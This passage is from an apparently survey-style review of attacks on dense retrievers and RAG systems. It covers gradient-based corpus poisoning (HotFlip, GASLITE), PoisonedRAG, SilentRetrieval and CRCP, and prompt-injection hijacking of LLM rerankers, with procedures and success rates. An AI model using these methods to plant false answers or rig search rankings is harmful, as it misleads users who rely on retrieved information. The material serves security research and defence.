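This is a first-order estimate, which treats the similarity as though it changed in a straight line between the two tokens. Only e′ · g differs between replacements, so the attack ranks them by that value. The full procedure has four steps:

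1. Start with a random passage from the collection, 50 tokens long.
2. Pick one position at random and use the estimate to find the 100 most promising tokens for it.
3. Try each of these tokens in the passage and compute the real similarity to a batch of the queries.
4. Keep the best version if it improves on the current passage, then return to step 2, for up to 5,000 rounds.

### The first results and an attempt to repeat them

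Zhong and colleagues tested their passages on queries not used in the optimization. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code on the same retrievers. The table shows the share of Natural Questions queries for which an adversarial passage reached the top 20. Contriever was trained without human relevance labels, and Contriever-MS is a version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. DPR, from Karpukhin and colleagues, and ANCE were both trained on labelled examples.

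| | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, repeated | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Contriever is far more vulnerable than the other retrievers. When a single 50-token passage was added to a collection of 2.7 million, Contriever returned it for most questions. Attacking the other four took many more passages, but with 500, Zhong and colleagues got adversarial passages into the results for at least half of the questions on all five retrievers.

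The reproduction mostly agrees with the original, except on Contriever-MS, where all six of Li and colleagues' results were higher. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, for example, they measured 95.3% instead of 34.9%. They suspect a typo in the original figure of 0.5% and asked about it but had received no reply. A single typo can't explain the whole difference, though, because it would affect only one of the six results.

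Li and colleagues also made the attack much faster. The original code took about four hours on one GPU to produce a passage, so 500 passages would have taken 83 days. They cut the time per passage to 15 minutes, or about five days for 500, by comparing the passage with the centroid of a batch of queries instead of with each query. The faster version did at least as well on DPR and ANCE and slightly worse on most of the Contriever tests. Results for single passages became less consistent, varying by about 20 percentage points between random starting texts on both Contriever models, but this variation mostly disappeared with ten or more passages.

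Zhong and colleagues found that the passages also work on collections the attacker did not design them for. They optimized 50 passages for Contriever on Natural Questions and added them to seven unrelated collections. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from Quora. The lowest figure was 69.6%, on a collection of arguments where the queries are whole paragraphs.

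However, the passages rarely transferred between retrievers. Fewer than 0.5% of queries returned passages built for a closely related model, such as Contriever passages tested on Contriever-MS, and none returned passages built for a different family of models. Li and colleagues also found in their reproduction that the attack generalizes poorly across models. Fine-tuning a public retriever may therefore make passages built for the public version useless, although this evidence comes from an early and fairly weak attack.

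The attack also failed against BM25. When Zhong and colleagues optimized passages for BM25 scores, they got texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, none of which reached the top 20 for any query. BM25 gives common words little weight, and a short passage can't contain the rarer words of thousands of queries.

An attacker may not need sample queries. Li and colleagues used ordinary passages from the collection instead, and found that adversarial passages making up only 0.01% of the collection could sometimes make the search results worse. The effect depended on the retriever and the size of the collection, and grew with the number of adversarial passages.

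### How GASLITE improves the search

These passages look like a jumble of tokens to a reader, which makes them of little use to a spammer. Zhong and colleagues therefore began each passage with a set false claim about the government and optimized only the rest. On Contriever, this reduced the share of questions reached from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

Ben-Tov and Sharif designed their attack, GASLITE, around this requirement. Each passage begins with the attacker's message, followed by a trigger of 100 tokens. The attacker needs the retriever's weights but not the documents in the collection. Each of the 100 rounds has three steps:

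1. Make 50 copies of the trigger, each with one random token changed, and average their gradients. This makes the estimate less dependent on one exact wording.
2. Choose 20 positions at random. For each in turn, use the averaged gradient to find the 128 most promising tokens.
3. Discard any token that would not survive conversion to text and back. Compute the exact similarity to the centroid for the rest, and keep the best one before moving to the next position.

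The check on conversion fixes a weakness in earlier attacks. Different lists of tokens can produce the same text, so a model's tokenizer, which follows fixed rules, may not recover the list an attacker chose. For example, an attacker might choose the tokens "sun" and "flower", but the tokenizer could turn "sunflower" into a single token with a different vector. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the tokens directly, which isn't realistic for someone who can only publish text. The reproduction used the same code, so its figures probably depend on the same assumption.

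In a test on the E5 retriever, a single passage about Harry Potter optimized with GASLITE ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of the queries used to optimize it. This share fell to 74.4% without the check on conversion, to 71.2% without gradient averaging, and to 80.7% when GASLITE changed only one position per round.

### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages and considered three kinds of attacker. The first knows the exact query. In tests on about 50 queries, GASLITE's passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers. A passage made by appending the query to the attacker's message ranked first 6% to 84% of the time, depending on the retriever. The message alone never reached the top ten.

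The second kind of attacker knows only the topic, which is closer to what a spammer would usually know. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages, Boston and the iPhone, each with 116 to 494 queries in MS MARCO. They used half the queries to optimize the passages and the other half to test them.

The third kind of attacker targets all searches, using passages optimized on about 25,000 general queries and tested on about 7,000 others. The table shows how often an adversarial passage reached the top ten for the test queries in the last two settings. MiniLM is an embedding model here, not the reranker of the same name in earlier sections.

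| | Similarity measure | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
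| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ten passages, about 0.0001% of the collection, reached most of the test queries on a topic for six of the nine retrievers. Attacking all queries is much harder, as the example with three vectors suggests. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarize the last column as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine are in that range. The two Contriever models are far above it and three are below it.

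Pasting in query text did as well as many of the optimized attacks on rerankers, but it mostly fails when the attacker has to cover a topic. With one passage per topic, a message followed by sample queries reached 16.4% of the test queries on Contriever and none on the other eight retrievers. Zhong and colleagues' attack did better than this on most models, but worse than GASLITE on all of them. On E5, it reached 17.4% of the test queries, while GASLITE reached 42.6%.

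The topic attacks also work on test queries that don't closely resemble the attacker's samples. When Ben-Tov and Sharif measured only the 30% of test queries least similar to any query used in the attack, the share of queries reached fell from 64% to 57% for the iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgages.

They also estimated how much a better search for adversarial text could improve the attack. They measured how often the centroid vectors themselves would appear in the results, as though a text existed whose embedding matched each one exactly. For queries on a single topic, GASLITE achieved most of this ideal attack's success on every retriever, so the geometry of the embeddings seems to limit the attack more than the difficulty of finding suitable text does. For general queries, a better search or more passages could still help on many of the models.

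Systems with a reranker may be harder to attack. With ten passages, GASLITE got at least one into the top 100 results for almost every query on a topic, whichever retriever it attacked. That would be enough to reach a typical reranker, but most of SentAttack's documents failed at the reranking stage.

### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable because the attack can lengthen a passage's vector. For one query, about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the best genuine passage scored 1.97 on Contriever-MS and the query scored 2.36 with itself, but GASLITE's passage scored 4.29. With cosine similarity, no passage can score higher than the query does with itself, which is 1. On E5, which uses cosine similarity, the adversarial passage scored 0.976 and the best genuine passage 0.905.

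The evidence that dot-product retrievers are generally more vulnerable than cosine ones is weaker. With ten passages per topic, the four dot-product retrievers in the table average 79% and the five cosine ones 52%. Without the two Contriever models, the dot-product average drops to 58%, and both remaining models are less vulnerable than Arctic and E5, which use cosine. One likely reason is that ANCE rescales its vectors in its last layer, which should leave an attacker little room to lengthen them. The two versions of MPNet give a somewhat fairer comparison because they share a pretrained model. The dot-product version was twice as vulnerable, but the two also differ in how they combine token vectors.

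The second explanation is anisotropy, meaning that a model's embeddings crowd together in one direction. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero, but some retrievers give much higher values to unrelated texts. This might help an attacker. If each of the three query vectors in the earlier example gets a third coordinate of 2, the centroid of the first two becomes (0.8, 0.4, 2), and its cosine with the third query rises from −0.18 to 0.78. But crowding alone doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed, because genuine passages share the common direction too, which raises the scores the attacker has to beat.

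Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers with more anisotropic embeddings tended to be easier to attack, and they propose that a widely spread set of queries needs more passages to cover it. For the cosine models, the average similarity between unrelated messages and queries gives a rough measure of how crowded the embeddings are. It was 0.69 on E5, 0.40 on GTR-T5, 0.17 on Arctic, 0.02 on MiniLM and 0.00 on MPNet. MiniLM and MPNet are the hardest to attack, but Arctic is easier to attack than E5 despite being much less crowded by this measure. With so few models, it is hard to separate the effect of anisotropy from other differences in design and training, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the cause to later work.

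Neither vector length nor unfamiliar queries fully explain Contriever's weakness. Extra length clearly helps the attacker, but it isn't known why GASLITE can produce such long vectors on Contriever and not on the dot-product version of MPNet. Contriever was also the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MS MARCO, the source of the test queries, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are weaker on unfamiliar kinds of query. But Contriever-MS, which was fine-tuned on MS MARCO, was almost as vulnerable to topic attacks.

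Many earlier studies of corpus poisoning targeted Contriever, but a success rate above 90% on Contriever is a poor guide to the risk for a system that uses MiniLM.

### Reusing the passages in a working system

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested their passages in Open WebUI, a popular chatbot program that can search a user's own documents. They installed it themselves with its default retriever, MiniLM, and loaded the seven Harry Potter books. They then inserted the ten passages from the MS MARCO experiment, which all contained the same insult about Harry, at random places in the first book. They didn't adapt the passages to the books or the questions.

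The program splits documents into smaller pieces before storing them, so some passages ended up mixed with ordinary text from the book. Even so, a piece with the insult was among the three retrieved for 65% of the 20 test questions, compared with 5% when the insult was inserted without triggers. The attack also changed some of the chatbot's answers, as the next section describes. The questions probably helped the attack, because they asked about Harry's character and several had a negative slant, such as whether he was egotistic.

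In another test, they promoted an invented phone brand. They generated 150 questions that a buyer might ask and added 200 passages promoting real rival phones to MS MARCO, including direct answers to such questions. Under E5, ten ordinary advertisements for the invented phone never reached the top ten. With GASLITE's triggers, they reached the top ten for 76.2% of the held-out questions. The iPhone, which had about 115,000 passages in the collection, appeared there for 75.0%.

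### Retrievers built on large language models

Many newer retrievers build on large language models instead of smaller models such as BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that these retrievers resist white-box corpus poisoning better than the older kind. Attacks were largely ineffective when the attacker had no access to the target and used passages built for another model. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models also tended to be more robust to the altered queries and documents they tested.

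The difference is not always large. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding and found the model about as vulnerable to topic attacks as the average older retriever. The 1.5-billion-parameter Stella was slightly more robust. When GASLITE targeted a single known query, its passage reached the top ten every time on both models. The two studies tested different models, and the choice of attack may also matter, since a retriever that resists a weak search for adversarial text may not resist a stronger one.

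The 2026 study also tested Ben-Tov and Sharif's suggestion that spreading out the embeddings makes a retriever safer. Li and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that encouraged its vectors to point in more varied directions, but this did not consistently make it more robust. Crowded embeddings may therefore help identify vulnerable retrievers without causing the vulnerability. They also indicated sensitivity to typos and other surface changes in the query more clearly than they indicated general weakness.

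### Better searches and models behind an API

GASLITE may not be the best way to search for adversarial text. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, June 2026) compared 14 search methods on topic attacks against four embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each method had the same computing budget and optimized a 30-token trigger. The best three were PAL, MAC and GCG, which researchers had developed to make chatbots answer harmful requests. GASLITE did worse than GCG, although it had beaten GCG in the earlier paper. The new comparison used a shorter trigger and different settings, so the best choice probably depends on the conditions.

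The same paper includes an attack on text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model whose weights are secret. Customers can send a text to the model through an API and receive the text's vector, but not the gradient. These vectors are enough to compute the centroid of a set of queries and measure how close a passage is to it.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found the text with random search, another method that researchers had used against chatbots. It replaces a short block of neighbouring tokens with random ones, tries many such changes, and keeps the best result. It relies entirely on exact checks and does not use HotFlip's estimate.

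Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized ten passages against an OpenAI embedding model on 61 queries about Harry Potter, using only the vectors the model returned. They added the passages to MS MARCO and tested them on 62 other queries. They did the same for E5, using GASLITE and the model's gradients. The success rates on the two models were between 72% and 76%, a difference of only two or three queries, so keeping the weights secret gave the OpenAI model little protection in this test. They believe the OpenAI attack is the most successful so far on a proprietary embedding model by someone with only this access.

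An attacker could do all of this without querying the targeted search engine, so rate limits on the engine would not help. The operator of the embedding service would see only a customer requesting many embeddings. The attacker does have to know which embedding model the engine uses, because passages rarely transfer from one model to another. The test used only one topic and one proprietary model, and Harry Potter queries may be easier to cover than those on a broader subject.

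## Poisoned passages in retrieval-augmented generation

An adversarial passage that reaches the top of a RAG system's search results affects the answer only if the language model uses it. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passage insulting Harry Potter, for example, changed only some of a chatbot's answers.

An attacker who wants the system to give a particular false answer therefore has to meet two conditions. The retriever must place the passage among the few that the model receives, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. For a single passage, the chance of success is

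P(attacker's answer) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer, if retrieved)

If the retriever returns the poisoned passage for 80% of questions and the model follows it for 60% of those, the attack succeeds on 48% of questions. Better retrieval alone could not raise this above 60%. The second rate must be measured on the questions for which retrieval succeeded, because the model may be easier or harder to mislead on the others.

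### How PoisonedRAG meets both conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) built an attack around these two conditions. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, calls it the first systematic demonstration of this kind of poisoning against language models. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and adds passages to the collection. The attacker can't see the collection or query the system's language model, but knows the exact question.

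The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore write each passage in two parts:

1. **The answer part.** GPT-4 writes about 30 words that support the false answer. The attacker gives this text and the question to a language model, and asks for a new text if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average.
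2. **The retrieval part.** In the black-box version, this is simply the question, placed in front of the answer part. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and uses the retriever's gradients to change its words, so that the whole passage moves closer to the question in embedding space.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 factual questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, with a collection of 2.7 million passages, HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million. They added five passages per question, and the system gave the language model the five passages that Contriever ranked highest, so the attack could supply every passage the model received.

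The attack's success rate is the share of questions for which the response contains the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box version succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4, its success rate was between 88% and 99%.

The white-box version was not consistently better, with rates between 74% and 99%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the gradient search slightly damages the meaning of some passages, and that an exact copy of the question may also make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

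The next table compares different kinds of passage on Natural Questions. In each case, the attacker added five passages per question.

| Content of the added passages | Share of the five retrieved passages | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Zhong and colleagues' optimized text | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimized only to steer the language model | 0% | 2% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
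| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and a false statement (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

The first three kinds met at most one condition and almost always failed. False statements alone worked fairly well even though they filled fewer than half of the places, because one or two can be enough to mislead the model. On HotpotQA, they filled 99% of the places and succeeded on every question, so adding the question did not help there.

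The fifth row is a prompt injection, a text that gives the model an instruction. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes this from knowledge poisoning, in which the passage only makes a false claim. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing in such a passage.

### Why 97% overstates the risk

Zou and colleagues also controlled how many of the five retrieved passages were adversarial. The table shows how often the black-box attack succeeded in each case.

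| Adversarial passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

One adversarial passage misled the model only about half the time, so the main results depend on pushing almost every genuine passage out of the model's input. Some later attacks, such as those in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG*, limit the attacker to one passage per question. Adding more passages improves the odds of retrieval but requires the attacker to get more text into the collection.

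The system's instructions also helped the attacker by discouraging the model from using its own knowledge to question a false claim. They required it to answer from the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there.

The success measure also slightly overstates the attack's success. Some of the texts GPT-4 wrote placed the false claim "in an alternate universe", and the answering model sometimes repeated this and then gave the correct answer. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, partly because they counted such responses as failed attacks.

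The strongest assumption is that the attacker knows the question, though the exact wording mattered only moderately. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of the questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 79% from MS MARCO. But the reworded questions were still about the same facts. On 1,000 questions that Zou and colleagues had not targeted, the black-box passages appeared in the results for only 0.3% and changed none of the answers. This makes the attack hard to notice, but an attacker has to prepare passages for each fact separately.

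### Fluent passages in larger collections

Gradient search leaves the first part of a white-box PoisonedRAG passage visibly garbled. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) presents an attack that keeps the whole passage readable and uses only one passage per question.

The attack starts from the passage that the retriever ranks first for the question. It uses gradients to select three positions and ten possible replacements for each, then tests combinations that change all three words together. A new noun, for example, may need a new verb to sound natural. The attack keeps the version with the highest value of

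similarity to the question − 0.1 × max(0, perplexity − 50)

The penalty applies only to text with a perplexity above 50, slightly higher than that of 95% of ordinary passages. After up to 500 rounds, Llama 2 adds a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's style. The attack checks that the sentence supports the false answer, fits the topic and keeps the perplexity within the limit.

Qian tested the attack on Contriever and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with GPT-4 judging whether each response endorsed the false answer. With 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 361,000 passages, the adversarial passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the system gave the false answer to 57.5%. On all of MS MARCO, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%.

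Llama 2 received only the first five passages, which included the adversarial one for 76.8% of the Natural Questions queries. If the attack succeeded only in these cases, the model followed the adversarial passage in about 75% of them.

Under the same conditions, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 48.2% of Natural Questions instead of 97%. Zou and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 48%, with one adversarial passage among five, although the models and success measures differed.

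Qian then enlarged the collection with other Wikipedia passages. The last two rows use a sample of 1,500 questions.

| Passages in the collection | Adversarial share | In the top ten | False answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

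Every question has its own adversarial passage in every row, and only the number of competing passages changes, so the second column does not show that the attacker needs very few passages. False answers fell faster than retrieval of the adversarial passages, which Qian attributes to the influence of genuine passages on the model. The adversarial passage may also have ranked sixth to tenth more often, where it counts as retrieved but the model never receives it.

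According to Qian, these results fit those of *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which compared 13 attacks and also found that larger collections weaken them. PoisonedRAG, however, lost almost no effectiveness in Zou and colleagues' test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, where it still succeeded on 95% of Natural Questions queries. This is probably because the five poisoned passages, which contained the exact question, still filled nearly all the places among the retrieved passages.

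Qian found two main ways in which SilentRetrieval fails:

- **The user words the question differently.** Nearly a third of the successful attacks (32.3%) did not hold up across three rewordings. In a sample of 200 such cases, the new wording changed what the retriever returned in 43.5%, the model hedged in 31.0% and other passages prevailed in 24.5%.
- **The model already knows the answer.** About 18% of the failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, on which the model kept to what it had learned in training.

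The passages were hard to distinguish from ordinary text. Their average perplexity was 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages. Human judges flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's. The attack passages also transferred to five other retrievers, including commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere, and reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions. Zhong and colleagues' passages almost never transferred, possibly because they contained no natural text on the topic.

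However, some of the false answers may not be due to the attack. When Qian left out the sentence with the false claim, the system was still scored as endorsing the false answer for 21.3% of questions. Zhong and colleagues' passages, which aren't designed to affect the answer, scored 38.4% in this test but only 1% in Zou and colleagues' test on the same dataset. The differences between attacks may still be informative, but the 57.5% figure probably overestimates how often the poison changes an answer.

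Surprisingly, when Qian added the false sentence to the original top-ranked passage without first optimizing it, the passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. Tamber and Lin had inserted unrelated sentences into top-ranked passages in a much larger collection, and most of those passages stayed in the top five. The two studies tested different retrievers, which may explain part of the gap.

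### What chunking and reranking do to an attack

Many RAG systems split documents into chunks before embedding them, then rerank the chunks they retrieve. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overestimated the danger of poisoned passages by leaving out chunking and reranking.

One of PoisonedRAG's passages shows how chunking can interfere with the attack. The passage is about 220 characters long and consists of a question about when the first iPhone SE came out, a sentence with a false date, a sentence that names the phone, and a closing remark. If the system cuts it after 128 characters, the first chunk contains the question and the false date, while the second names the phone without a date. A cut right after the question would weaken the attack more, because the first chunk would be easy to retrieve but contain no answer.

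Nie and colleagues measure this loss with a signal retention rate:

highest similarity between the question and any chunk ÷ similarity between the question and the whole document

With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG. They estimate that a chunk needs about 0.70 to survive reranking reliably.

Nie and colleagues then compared a system that only retrieves with one that also splits and reranks. The table shows the attack success rate with GPT-4o as the language model. Joint-GCG uses the gradients of both the retriever and a language model. The RAG Paradox is a black-box attack, and CRCP is their own method.

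| | Natural Questions, retriever only | Natural Questions, full pipeline | HotpotQA, full pipeline | MS MARCO, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.2% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% | 34.8% | 35.8% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 89.2% |

PoisonedRAG lost about 75 percentage points on Natural Questions and Joint-GCG about 62, while CRCP lost less than one.

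CRCP starts with a draft by GPT-4o in the style of an encyclopedia. The document consists of several passages, each of which covers the question and supports the false answer, so any one of them can work alone. The attack then splits the document in many different ways and changes words to maximize

1.0 × retrieval + 2.0 × reranking + 0.5 × coherence − 0.3 × boundary

The first two terms are a chunk's scores under a surrogate retriever and a surrogate reranker. The coherence term measures how close the vectors of the chunk's words are to the question's vector, so it rewards relevance as much as coherence. The boundary term is the change in the retrieval score when the chunk's edges shift slightly. In the main setting, the attacker has surrogates of the same type as the target's models but does not know the chunk size.

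Optimizing only for retrieval gave a success rate of 14.2%, about the same as PoisonedRAG. Success was 55.8% without the reranking term, 43.4% without the coherence term and 61.3% without the boundary term. Removing the coherence term therefore reduced success the most, although Nie and colleagues call the reranking term the most important.

Smaller chunks weakened CRCP somewhat. With 128-character chunks, its success rate was roughly 80% to 86% when the system embedded each chunk separately, and roughly 70% to 77% with late chunking, in which the embedding model processes the whole document before the system divides it.

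Reranking plausibly hurts attacks designed only for a retriever, and SentAttack lost most of its success in the same way. But PoisonedRAG's large drop in success is hard to explain. Splitting documents into 512-character chunks shouldn't affect a 220-character passage, which fits whole into one chunk. A reranker also wouldn't necessarily reject a passage that begins with the exact question and then appears to answer it, since Tamber and Lin found that copying the query to the start raised even random passages. The drop would make more sense if the adversarial passages were parts of longer documents.

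Nie and colleagues' success measure may also be lenient. In the system without chunking or reranking, PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 88.2%, yet 32.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both the attacker's answer and the correct one.

Qian found a much smaller effect. Adding a cross-encoder reranker lowered SilentRetrieval's presence in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2% and its false answers from 57.5% to 46.8%. When the attacker included the reranker's score in the optimization, these figures rose to 79.4% and 51.2%. Both studies suggest that a reranker protects less against attackers who prepare for it, but their estimates of how much it helps against other attackers differ widely.

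### What decides the outcome in practice

The proportion of adversarial text seems to matter more than the number of adversarial passages. In Zou and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the attack succeeded on 54% of questions when one of the five passages given to the model was adversarial, but on 41% when five of 50 were. Giving the model more passages takes more computation, however, and an attacker can respond by adding more adversarial ones. In Qian's test, using three adversarial passages per question instead of one raised the share of false answers from 57.5% to 69.2%.

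This also suggests that questions with many good sources are harder to attack than obscure ones, for which the retriever may return no correct passage alongside the false one.

A model's own knowledge offers some protection, but more advanced models aren't necessarily harder to fool. In Nie and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, CRCP succeeded on 95.9% of questions with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and on 94.8% with the much smaller and older Vicuna. These three studies all used language models from before 2026, so the results may not apply to current ones.

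Systems that assess retrieved passages before using them did only slightly better. Zou and colleagues tested two such systems, Self-RAG and CRAG, and the black-box attack succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions. These systems mainly check whether a passage is relevant, and a passage that gives a false answer to the exact question is highly relevant.

An agent that writes its own searches is a harder target. Zou and colleagues tested a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning about a question and searching for information. The black-box attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, well below its rates against the basic system. This is probably in part because the attacker knew the user's question but not the searches that the agent would write. The agent searched a fixed collection that already contained the adversarial passages.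 Against an assistant that searches the web, an attacker would also not know the searches, and would need a search engine to index the page and rank it highly.

All three studies also insert the passages directly, so they do not address who can write to the collection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, from a study of training-data poisoning, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Qian asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience to assess passages from each attack. They thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would probably survive an initial review, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's. The test covered only 50 passages per attack and did not account for an editor's history or later checks by other editors.

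A short-lived edit to the original site can still be useful to an attacker. Once a RAG system has copied it, the false claim can affect answers across queries and sessions until the operator updates or removes the copy, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. A company's private collection is harder for outsiders to reach, but an employee could add a false document. Qian's results suggest that the document would also face less competition in a small collection.

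## Attacks on language models that rank documents

A cross-encoder is trained only to score relevance, so it scores a command inside a document like any other text. An LLM reranker gets its task from a prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, the query and the documents in a single stream of tokens. The model cannot reliably distinguish the operator's tokens from those of a web page. It is also trained to follow instructions, so it may follow one that an attacker has put in a document.

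An attacker can write such a command openly, or search for text that raises the document's rank without a visible command. The search resembles attacks on BERT rankers, but the commands exploit a weakness those rankers don't have.

### What one document can influence

Operators use LLMs to rank documents in four main ways, which expose the ranking to different degrees.

| Mode | What the model receives | What it returns | What one document can influence |
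|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One document | A relevance score | Its own score |
| Pairwise | Two documents | The more relevant one | Each comparison it takes part in |
| Setwise | A few documents | The most relevant one | The choice in each group it joins |
| Listwise | A group of documents | The whole group in order | The order of the whole group |

A pairwise system that compares every pair of 100 documents makes 4,950 comparisons, and each document takes part in 99 of them. A document that wins all 99 comes first, but it can't affect the other 4,851 comparisons. In listwise mode, a document could also change the order of the other documents, for example by making the model place a particular one last.

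The studies of hidden commands below cover only the last three modes. Pointwise ranking may also be vulnerable, since a document could inflate its own score, as some did with the LLM judges described earlier.

### Commands hidden in documents

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of command. Decision objective hijacking tells the model to stop judging relevance and return the passage that contains a certain marker, which the attacker has put in the same passage as the command. Decision criteria hijacking keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the marker counts for more than the content. The first kind has to fit the answer format in the operator's prompt, so the attacker needs to know or guess the ranking mode, which the second kind doesn't require.

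Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated and extended these experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They gave each model two passages, or four in the setwise and listwise modes, with different levels of relevance to a TREC query. After recording the model's choice, they added a command to a passage it had not chosen. The attack succeeded if the model then chose that passage or put it first. The table shows the success rates for the queries from 2019 when the command was at the end of the passage.

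| | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
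| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

These rates are mostly close to the original ones, with the largest differences on the smaller Qwen3 models. For example, criteria hijacking in pairwise mode succeeded on Qwen3-8B in 26.8% of the original tests but 8.0% of the repeated ones. The table omits objective hijacking in listwise mode because Yin and colleagues had to correct an error in the original command.

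Both teams conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable, probably because they follow instructions better. The trend is uneven, however. In pairwise mode, criteria hijacking succeeded 75.3% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and less often on the next two sizes. It was also less effective on Gemma-3-27B than on the 12-billion-parameter version (91.6%).

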